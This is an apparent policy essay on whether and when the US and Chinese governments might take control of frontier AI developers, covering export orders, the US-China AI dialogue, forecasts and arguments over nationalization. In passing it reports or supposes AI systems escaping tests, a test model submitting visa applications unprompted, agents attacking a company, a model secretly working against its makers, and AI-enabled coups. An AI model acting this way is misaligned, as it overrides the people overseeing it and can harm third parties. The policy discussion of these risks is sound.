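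On this evidence, the Chinese military is probably at least experimenting with Chinese language models, but their developers' direct role is unproven. Because of secrecy, the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be in a country where a company can sue the defense ministry and a judge publishes the facts. The developers' role also matters less than it does in the United States. A developer that publishes its weights cannot enforce usage restrictions, and under China's official approach to military AI, the state makes the final decision even if a company objects.

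### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review describes five situations in which Beijing might take harder measures. The first is when a developer has become indispensable but resists official guidance, especially on military or security matters. The second is a serious incident, such as a cyberattack, help with a biological weapon or widespread unrest. The third is a war or acute crisis, for instance over Taiwan. The fourth is when American developers cross a dangerous capability threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's. The fifth is when Chinese developers come to rely on foreign data centers or investors in ways Beijing finds unacceptable.

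Even then, one analyst forecasts, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, a larger role for the Party, mandatory government access and limits on foreign use of the models. They would take ownership only if these measures failed. This forecast fits the powers China already has.

The main reason for restraint is that a takeover could drive away the people who make a developer useful. Even those who stayed might stop taking risks if they had to report to a ministry and get approval for every experiment. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese policy documents show signs of this concern. They emphasize attracting talent, reforming pay and letting people move between companies and research institutes.

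The argument that a state takeover would drive researchers away is somewhat weaker in China than in the United States, where OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft together. The Chinese government can make it hard for researchers to go abroad, though travel limits may also discourage Chinese researchers in California from coming home. A takeover would be most tempting in a war, when officials might care more about controlling the current model than about having a good one in two years.

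### How each government alarms the other

Chinese analysts saw the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington will not let a company's values limit a technology it considers strategic, according to The Cairo Review. They drew the same conclusion from the reports of Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. Earlier events, such as a former NSA director joining OpenAI's board, seemed to fit this view. American developers add to the suspicion when they compare AI to nuclear weapons, because Chinese officials who assume that the companies and the government work together may take the comparison as a statement of US intentions.

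American analysts often make the same mistake in reverse and treat Chinese developers as effectively nationalized. If Beijing required early access to every new model, many in Washington would probably see it as preparation for military use, although Trump's June order created a voluntary version of such access. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will see the Fable 5 restriction more as further evidence that American developers belong to a national security system than as a safety measure.

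The United States and China disagree most openly over chip controls. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. On December 1, the ministry called the rule an attempt to suppress Chinese AI and objected to American blacklists of companies with alleged military ties, as quoted by 蕭 in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers must keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

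Even proposals to slow AI development can look like a competitor's tactic. After Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published essays on November 30 calling for more caution, leading Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the pace should depend on evidence and markets, not on powerful people with their own interests. But he favored safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation, and the experts supported working with the United States on safety.

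The United States and China each have some reason to fear the other's use of AI, since the NSA reportedly uses Mythos and Chinese military units ask for DeepSeek. A safety test and preparation for military use can look alike from abroad. A government that keeps its test results secret to protect its own networks also withholds evidence that might reassure its rival.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

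Trump and Xi agreed in May to start new talks on AI safety. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials say Washington could use the talks to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing therefore also has a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. Later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from the two governments that are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

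An incident channel has to specify what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report it and how much it must disclose. Suppose a Chinese model escapes from a test and enters an American hospital's network. A call within an hour might convince Washington that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack, while a call three weeks later would be of little use. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November session to settle these details, agree on what counts as a major risk and set consequences for a side that fails to report. Bessent also expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

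The details of the channel were still undecided when Trump and Xi met on November 19, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the new agreement. In its summary, China said AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

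Bessent's two phrases also differ in scope, since "any" military decision would include a drone choosing which truck to hit, while "major" actions might not. Human involvement could mean approving a list of 1,000 targets with one click or examining each target separately. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An agreement would also be hard to verify, because a strike looks the same from outside whether a person or a program approved it. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

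UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the date of the second session, but there appears to be no public report that it took place. By early December, the dialogue had produced one confirmed session, an agreement to create an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, which is a more demanding subject.

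### What the June cutoff showed other states

The Commerce Department's June order made no exception for allies, so British banks and Japanese ministries counted as "foreign persons" just as Chinese companies did. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's best models without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Americans lost access too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. If a developer could check nationality quickly, a future order might cut off only foreigners, and fewer American customers would complain.

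Woodward and Rogoyski place the danger in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. A government can fix many of these failings without a frontier model. The danger grows as models improve, especially in cyber defense. A state that loses access to frontier models while its attackers keep theirs may learn of flaws in its power grid only when someone exploits them.

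### Building a model at home

A state can avoid this dependence by training its own models. The French developer Mistral, for example, could supply the French government with models even if American companies could not. A domestic model may be good enough for routine office work.

Keeping up with the frontier is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the most advanced models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. If Japan spent $1 billion to match the leading models this year, it would have to spend between $8 billion and about $43 billion to match them again in three years at that rate. A larger budget would not provide experienced researchers, and American companies could outbid a ministry for those it trained.

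### Using open-weight models

Foreign officials cannot switch off an open-weight model that a government runs on its own computers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips. A ministry could afford that many chips, though it would need many more to serve thousands of users.

Kimi K3 also shows the drawbacks. It scored 32 percent on a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, well below the leading closed models but above the previous best open-weight model's 24 percent. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot warns that it may make unexpected decisions when instructions are unclear. Users have to set and enforce their own limits, which Woodward and Rogoyski think any organization can learn to do.

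Relying on open-weight models also carries political risk, because the strongest ones now come from China. A British defense ministry that relied on one would worry Washington and perhaps its own security services, since hidden behavior is hard to find in a model's weights. Beijing could also stop its developers from publishing new models, in which case the old copies would still work but would soon be far behind. The Cairo Review nevertheless expects interventions like the June order to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad.

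Chips are also a weak point. HeadTopics reports that the November rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with US headquarters. The rule is meant to keep the chips from Chinese customers, but a Brazilian company that wants to run an open-weight model in São Paulo may also need American permission for its chips, while an American competitor in the same city does not.

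### Guaranteed access

An ally needs a commitment from the US government to guarantee its access. A contract with a developer is not enough, because Anthropic could not have kept any promise that conflicted with the June order. The ally might ask for a standing export license, several months' notice before any cutoff, and a copy of the weights on its own military network. These weights would soon be out of date, like the copy of o3 at Los Alamos, so the agreement should also cover new versions.

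The United States would hesitate to send model weights abroad, where it would have to rely on another country's security to protect them. It might also break a promise of access in a crisis, when an ally would need it. A guarantee is therefore most credible if breaking it would hurt the United States. Britain can offer testing by its AI Security Institute, which helps American officials judge their own country's models. The Netherlands has stronger leverage because ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Using that leverage would hurt both sides, but having it might make the United States less tempted to cut off access suddenly.

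### Shared projects

States that cannot afford to train frontier models alone could train them together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of companies, the United States and its allies. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded, and gradually take over the remaining frontier training runs, hosting them at a few well-protected sites. Members would gain access to scarce chips. Belfield argues that the project would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or state.

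The June order, issued after he wrote, makes his proposal more attractive to allies but also reveals a weakness. If the weights and most of the chips were in the United States, a president could cut off the other members just as he could cut off customers. Britain and Japan would need copies on their own territory or a legal right to keep using the model. Each additional copy would give thieves another target, so protecting the allies' access with local copies would make the weights less secure.

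A project without the United States would avoid this problem but start much further behind. Its members would also have to agree on who may use the model for war. A country that wanted it for offensive cyber operations could end up arguing with a partner over the same kinds of restrictions that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon.

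## When states would take control

In June 2026, the US government required Anthropic to get a license for two models, then dropped the requirement 18 days later. People who expect a government takeover can cite the order as evidence, though its quick end also supports those who doubt one. The main accounts of when states would take control differ on what would make a government act and how far it would go. Most are specific enough to compare with events up to early December 2026.

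### A government project by 2028

In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made the best-known forecast. He expected AI to improve until a demonstration frightened officials, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and a government project would be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

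He does not think the government has to own the companies. They might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing does. He reasons that startups cannot keep out Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command a weapon this powerful. He expects officials to agree as soon as they believe superintelligence is coming.

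He models the timing on the Covid pandemic. In late February 2020, few American officials took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. This shows that a government can move fast after long neglect. However, officials in 2020 could see deaths rise every day. A frontier model's abilities show up mainly in test results, which experts may dispute, as they did with the Fable 5 jailbreak.

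*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a commentator's review of his forecasts up to May 21, 2026, found that most of his predictions about technology and energy were on track, but that most of his political ones had not come true or had gone the other way. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and no coalition of democracies had formed. Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would run the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but in November 2025 the US administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to an Emirati and a Saudi company. The review calls its political verdict provisional because some of his deadlines run to 2028.

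Aschenbrenner's record has improved a little since May. He was right that demonstrations would alarm officials, who reacted to Mythos and Fable 5 within weeks or days. OpenAI's agents also attacked a real company, which is close to the kind of demonstration he described. But the government responded with a temporary license and a voluntary accord, and so far it has not started the project he predicted. Even its Genesis Mission relies on private companies' models.

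He also expected the project to come "in one form or another", which is loose enough that a supporter could count the accord as the project. A fairer test is whether at least two leading developers have pooled their researchers or chips under a government-directed body by the end of 2028. If AI is doing most AI research by then and the developers still compete as private companies, his account is wrong.

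### Control in small steps

In 2024, Cheng and Katzke described soft nationalization, expecting the US government to add controls one at a time as its security concerns grew. They listed thirteen groups of measures, such as closer oversight, limits on customers, staff vetting and shareholdings. They thought some combination of these would nearly always give officials the control they wanted, so a complete takeover would be a last resort. A takeover would also be hard because companies such as Google have built their frontier research into the rest of their business.

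*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* supports this view with the example of electricity. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and the government is mostly a customer. The same is true of steel and computing. The comparison is weaker if a lead of a few months in AI could decide a war, which nobody believed about electricity.

Cheng and Katzke's account fits 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's does. The government sought early access to models, restricted one developer's releases, excluded that developer from military contracts and obtained promises of outside audits, while every developer stayed in private hands. Cheng and Katzke expected control to escalate, but it has both tightened and loosened. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in 2025, and the June license lasted less than three weeks.

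Events have also weakened one of their reasons, that American faith in free markets would make officials reluctant to own companies. By late 2026, the government had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has reportedly considered a stake in Nvidia too, though he said on November 23 that he was worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Most of the government's investments are small, and the 10 percent stake in Intel accounts for most of the roughly $10 billion it had committed by February.

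The main objection to Cheng and Katzke is that legal and financial obstacles matter much less to a government that thinks the country's survival is at stake. The June order supports this because the Commerce Department acted on doubtful authority after a few days of alarm. Legal obstacles may still affect how long a control lasts, since a company can challenge it in court once the alarm has passed.

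Cheng and Katzke give no dates, and almost any mild intervention fits their account. A jump from voluntary testing to state ownership within a few weeks would count against it. So would several more years of rapid progress in which governments gave up the controls they had. Barnett and Scher think the second outcome is very unlikely. They have seen no credible explanation of how light regulation could last once AI becomes important to armies and economies.

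*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, combines Aschenbrenner's fast timeline with something closer to soft nationalization. In the scenario, China starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026 and steals the leading American developer's model weights in early 2027. The US government then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. In October 2027, after a leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers, officials join a committee that oversees the company. They consider replacing its chief executive but back down when employees protest. As far as outsiders can tell, China has not started to nationalize its AI research and still steers private developers instead. The events involving the US government are not due until 2027.

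### Four triggers

The Cairo Review essay predicts that Washington will move through three stages. The government would first get more information about models, then require its permission for some releases, and finally bring developers into classified work and gain a claim on their computing power in a crisis. Government ownership of developers would become a serious option only if these measures failed or a crisis intervened. The essay names four triggers that could push the government toward the third stage or past it.

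One trigger is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or carrying out long research projects alone. Mythos was an early case, and the June restrictions followed. But crossing a threshold is not enough on its own. In September, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra without needing a license, although it was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cyber risk. The Cairo Review adds that the trigger is stronger if the developer admits that general release is unsafe. That may partly explain why the two models were treated differently, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public and OpenAI presented Astra as safe to sell with its safeguards on.

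Officials may also act when they lose track of what developers are doing, for instance by learning too late of a training run or a jump in capability. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force had warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Pentagon's Emil Michael is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems early. Requesting information is the mildest form of control, although officials backed the request with a threat. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

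According to the essay, the third trigger is military dependence, which will probably lead the state to demand assured access and the right to override a developer. The Pentagon had already made such a demand of Anthropic in February, so this part of the essay explains an earlier event. The Pentagon's next steps fit less well, because it expelled Anthropic and signed agreements with other developers, which made it less dependent on any one of them. Dependence seems likely to lead to a takeover only when a single developer has something the military needs and refuses to supply it.

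The last trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole that gives a rival computing power abroad, or evidence that a rival's military use of frontier models threatens the American lead. Nothing on that scale has happened. The closest case is Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centers, and Washington responded in November by restricting the chips rather than tightening control of its own developers. The war with Iran did not lead the government to take over AI developers either, but Iran has no frontier developer and could not have overtaken the United States in AI.

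So far, the triggers have predicted officials' concerns better than their actions. The Cairo Review did better in predicting that control would advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. It also expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for formal review and mandatory reporting, but by December neither was a general federal requirement. The account would be hard to defend if a Chinese breakthrough and a serious AI-enabled attack both occurred and Washington still relied on voluntary promises.

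### When ownership would be worth its cost

A simple model with invented numbers can show why a government might require licenses in a crisis but still not buy or seize a company. In the model, control helps the state avoid risks and gain military value, but it also drives away researchers, causes delays, requires compensation and makes allies distrustful. The state moves to a stronger form of control when the added benefits outweigh the added drawbacks.

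| Form of control | Total benefit | Total cost | Benefit minus cost | Benefit minus cost if benefits triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 3 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Release authority | 6 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Ownership | 8 | 20 | −12 | 4 |

In normal times, the state introduces reporting because it gains 3 and loses 1. It stops there because release authority would gain it another 3 but lose it another 4. Moving from release authority to ownership would be far worse, gaining it another 2 but losing it another 15.

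A shock, such as a model shutting down a power grid, might triple all the benefits. Release authority would then add benefits of 9 against drawbacks of 4, so the state would take it. Ownership would still add benefits of only 6 against drawbacks of 15. Once the fear faded and the benefits returned to their old level, release authority would no longer be worth keeping. The events of June roughly followed this pattern, though Anthropic's commitments to settle the dispute also gave officials a reason to lift the license.

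After the shock, ownership is better than no control because its benefit of 24 exceeds its cost of 20. That comparison doesn't justify nationalization, because release authority gives the state most of the same benefit for a quarter of the cost.

Several changes could make ownership the best choice:

- A much larger shock would do it, but benefits would have to rise to more than 7.5 times their normal level.
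- Ownership could become cheaper. If benefits have tripled, its total cost would have to fall from 20 to below 11. A major war might achieve this by making researchers more willing to work for the state and allies more willing to accept it.
- Release authority could become unavailable, for example because a court strikes it down. The state would then compare ownership with reporting, and benefits would only have to rise to more than 3.8 times their normal level. A ruling that protects companies from a moderate control could therefore make a takeover more likely in an emergency.
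- Ownership could offer something that the other forms cannot, such as putting every developer's chips to work on one model.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that combining the country's AI computing under one organization would by itself bring larger training runs forward by about a year. With full government support, a training run could have reached about 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, which is 3,000 times the threshold in California's law. The project's yearly cost would have been a smaller share of GDP than NASA's budget was during the Apollo program. Nobody had started such a project by December 2026, so the 2027 date is now hard to meet. A year would still be a large gain when the leading developers are only months apart, as long as researchers stayed and worked as well as before.

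Companies can also lower the cost of ownership by offering shares. According to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5 percent would be worth about $43 billion, nearly five times what the government put into Intel. But such a small stake is cheap because it gives the state little of the benefit that the table assigns to ownership.

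### What forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy studied how earlier technologies such as the computer and the atomic bomb came about. The participants then estimated how likely it was that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first example of an advanced type of AI called AIR-10, if someone in the United States developed it first, by 2035.

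The participants' average answer was 34 percent, with the experts at 40 percent and the forecasters at 28. They were very unsure, with a 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent. They thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium (14 percent), followed by a single private contractor (9 percent), a nationalized company (4 percent), a government laboratory (4 percent), and legal compulsion of a private company (3 percent). If the government did lead, they therefore saw only about a one in five chance that it would take over or compel a company.

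Other forecasts rely on larger but less carefully chosen groups. In November 2025, before the disputes over Claude and Fable 5, 82 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 20 percent chance of this happening before 2029. In December 2024, forecasters on an older Metaculus question, *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI*, gave a 12 percent chance that this group would belong to a nationalized body.

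On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the odds that the US government would take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 stood at 30 percent in April 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent on Metaculus for control of any AI company, which should be more likely than control of OpenAI in particular. The Manifold question runs a year longer, but that year would have to be very eventful to explain the gap. Manifold's odds had also jumped by 15 points when Aschenbrenner published his essays in June 2024, although the government had done nothing new.

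A smaller market, Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?*, stood at 14 percent in April 2026 with few traders. Under its rules, being able to override the company's leaders on deploying models counts as control. The June license might have met this condition for 18 days on a loose reading, though a strict judge would say that Anthropic's managers still ran the company. Much of the disagreement about the chance of nationalization comes from such differences in definition.

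Bets on a government shareholding changed fastest. On June 5, Trump called a public partnership with AI companies "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed taking half of their stock through a one-time tax. Within three days, the odds of the government holding a stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent, according to Prediction Hunt, a site for prediction-market traders (*OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*, 2026). The site warned that a deal would probably need approval from Congress and perhaps the consent of existing shareholders, which is hard to arrange in seven months. With less than a month left, no such deal appears to have been announced. Traders seem to have focused too much on politicians' statements rather than on how long a deal takes.

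### Why a state might act late or make mistakes

Governments act on the benefits they perceive, which can differ greatly from the real ones. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that developers' technical teams are the first to know what a new model can do, and that some dangers arise before release, during training or internal use. She suggests a reporting channel modeled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical report took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster reporting would have helped little with Fable 5, however, because officials had nobody independent to check Jassy's warning.

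Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct. Developers keep test results private to protect their business, and the June order classifies the government's own benchmark. If officials wrongly conclude that a model is harmless or dangerous, outside experts may never see the evidence they would need to object. The Cairo Review considers it unwise to keep model evaluations classified as AI gets closer to improving itself.

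Companies can persuade officials to wait, as Sacks reportedly did on their behalf in May when he helped delay the executive order. Companies may also favor controls that hurt their competitors more than themselves. Government shareholdings add another conflict of interest. If Washington owned part of Nvidia, a limit on large training runs would reduce chip sales and the value of the government's shares. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the government would be a referee with a stake in the teams. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

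Elections affect both how much danger leaders see and what they can do about it. Trump does not share the fear that people could lose control of AI and says nobody can slow its development, according to iDNES.cz. He is therefore likely to see less benefit in state control than Aschenbrenner expects any president to see. The Democrats who will run Congress from January are more likely to investigate government shareholdings than to approve new ones, so a purchase may become harder to make even if a reporting law becomes easier to pass. The next president takes office in January 2029, after Aschenbrenner's window closes. If that president takes the danger more seriously, the government could still act as Aschenbrenner predicts, but later.

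Official procedures are also slow compared with AI development. Stan counts the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days from its first official meeting on October 15, so the deadline falls around February 12. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it slightly earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only a month after that meeting.

A national project would take much longer to set up than a task force. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's study of how to build one, warns that it would be hard to establish and secure, and claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American developers. If so, a government that seized a developer today might be guarding secrets that China already has. Even without theft, delay could defeat the purpose. Suppose Congress responds to a new model's hacking skills by funding a secure site that takes 18 months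 to build. If open-weight models stay about six months behind the frontier, anyone could download a model with the same skills a year before the site opens.

Aschenbrenner accepts that the government will probably be late and clumsy, so he would rather it started a couple of years early. In the illustrative model, if delay reduces the total benefit of ownership from 8 to 6, ownership offers no more than release authority does. A larger shock would not change that, because tripling both benefits keeps them equal.

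## Whether military importance justifies state control

Even if governments do end up taking over frontier AI, that would not show that they should. Armed forces already depend on many private suppliers, so the case for state control needs more than military usefulness. It has four premises:

1. Frontier models are comparable to strategic weapons.
2. Private companies cannot keep the models secure, or should not command them even if they can.
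3. The state would do both better.
4. Milder measures would not be enough.

Someone can accept the first two and still oppose nationalization, if they expect the state to be a worse owner.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

American officials now often compare AI to the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later.

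The comparison would be apt if AI could give one state a decisive advantage, which is doubtful against a nuclear-armed rival. A model that can break into well-protected networks could still do enormous damage, and a thief would need only one copy of it.

A nuclear warhead kills people when a leader launches it, but Gibbons points out that an AI model causes harm after its release, when some users put it to malicious use. Who may use a model, and with what safeguards, therefore matters at least as much as who owns it.

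A government is also unlikely to get a monopoly on AI. Poneman (2024), a former US deputy energy secretary, writes in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that advanced AI could change the security environment as much as the atomic bomb did, but that it is too late for governments to monopolize its development. Even if the United States nationalized every American developer, anyone could still download Chinese models that are only months behind.

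The nuclear comparison can also lead to bad decisions. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research center CISAC, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. The June order on Fable 5 had this flaw, since it shut down a whole model over one reported jailbreak.

The first premise is therefore true of some capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in critical software, but not of everything a frontier model does. This favors controls on those capabilities over control of the whole company.

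### Who should command frontier models

Companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined foreign state without their own government's help. That supports the first half of the second premise, but a government can provide such help without owning the company.

The other half of the argument is about legitimacy. Gibbons compares the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, to the heads of frontier developers, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility.

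Objecting that one person makes the decision is a weak argument for giving it to the president instead, because the solution to that problem is to involve more people. According to Gibbons, most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, members of Congress have proposed limits on it, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide.

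Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, treats ownership of AI as a question of popular sovereignty. He wants the public to use the Defense Production Act to take AI from the "oligarchs" without paying them. This plan faces a political obstacle as well as legal ones, because Ackerman objects to the AI industry embedding itself in the security state, yet the Act gives its powers to the president, who commands the security state. To put the public in charge, Congress would also have to decide who governs the seized companies and how voters could remove those people.

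In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) support public ownership for reasons that have little to do with defense. Under their proposal, if investors gave up on the two companies, the government would turn their research arms into national laboratories overseen by Congress and regulate their data centers like water or power utilities. Models would be open to inspection, carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

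Their condition has not been met, since investors bid up Anthropic's shares on the first day of trading in November. Their proposal also leaves room for private competitors, so it would not give the state a monopoly. Their reasons fit poorly with the military case. They expect the companies to struggle because the best models perform alike, lose their value within months and face free competitors, but a technology with those traits would make a poor secret weapon.

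### Whether the state would be a safer owner

The best safety argument for a government project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, though she does not advocate one. Developers have reason to relax their precautions when a rival moves ahead, and she notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed for this. A single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful American competitor would overtake it.

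Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would vote before the project trained a model, moved to the next stage of training, used the model internally or gave it new permissions. Each time, the staff would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and the board could approve the step only by a supermajority. She doubts that anyone can yet produce such evidence for much more advanced models, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

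Most of these safeguards do not depend on state ownership. Congress could require private developers to let staff stop a training run, or set up an outside board to approve the next stage. A single project mainly adds an end to competition between American developers.

Replacing several developers with a single project could make losing control of a dangerous model much less likely. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of such a model. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23 percent. A single project would be safer in this respect even if it were four times as risky as any one of the developers, because its risk would be 20 percent.

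However, Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to expect a smaller benefit. Regulation could restrain a race between companies, and competitors have reasons to examine each other's models and publish safety research. China might respond to a single American project by speeding up its own. And if the United States had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically hard to pause even with a comfortable lead.

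The effect on theft is also uncertain. One project would have fewer separate systems to guard and could use the government's best security. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it sooner and with more resources. State control does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

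Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects politics to distort the decisions of any developer the government owns, even in part. He points out that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. He also cites threats by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission against broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war. Officials with a stake in a developer could put similar pressure on it over its model's answers, which reach millions of people. Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

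His warnings about political pressure are well supported, but he does not explain how market competition would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing model weights. One of his main examples is also weaker evidence than it seems. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that airlines had so thoroughly captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set their fares and routes, that the government should abolish it. The board regulated private airlines rather than owned them, so the example shows that regulators can be captured too.

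The Cato Institute is more worried about what presidents can already do. It argues that the executive can declare a model dangerous without meeting any set criteria, publishing its reasons or offering an appeal, so a company cannot challenge the decision in court. A president could use this power to punish a developer whose model he considered "too woke". Cato's argument somewhat understates what courts can do. Judge Rita Lin examined the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic and rejected them, and Rasser reports that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June order on Fable 5 within two weeks. But a lawsuit is a slow remedy for a company whose product is offline, and Anthropic chose to settle.

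The third premise is strongest when applied to guarding sites and detecting foreign spies, where governments have experience and powers that companies lack. It is much weaker when applied to deciding what to research or what a model may output.

### How control could concentrate power

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker AI than it did. And it would probably have close ties to the president. Officials could promise to share access or limit the project's powers, but they could break those promises. A company that faces competitors, by contrast, has to sell good models to survive.

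For these reasons, Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it calls this very uncertain. It assumes a lower risk of losing control of AI than many other researchers do, and says a higher risk could change its answer. That answer could also be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes the worst case, in which AI helps someone seize power. Anyone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many would refuse. Future AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A leader could replace people with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could train AI that appears to serve the state but secretly serves him. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for planning, hacking or weapons design.

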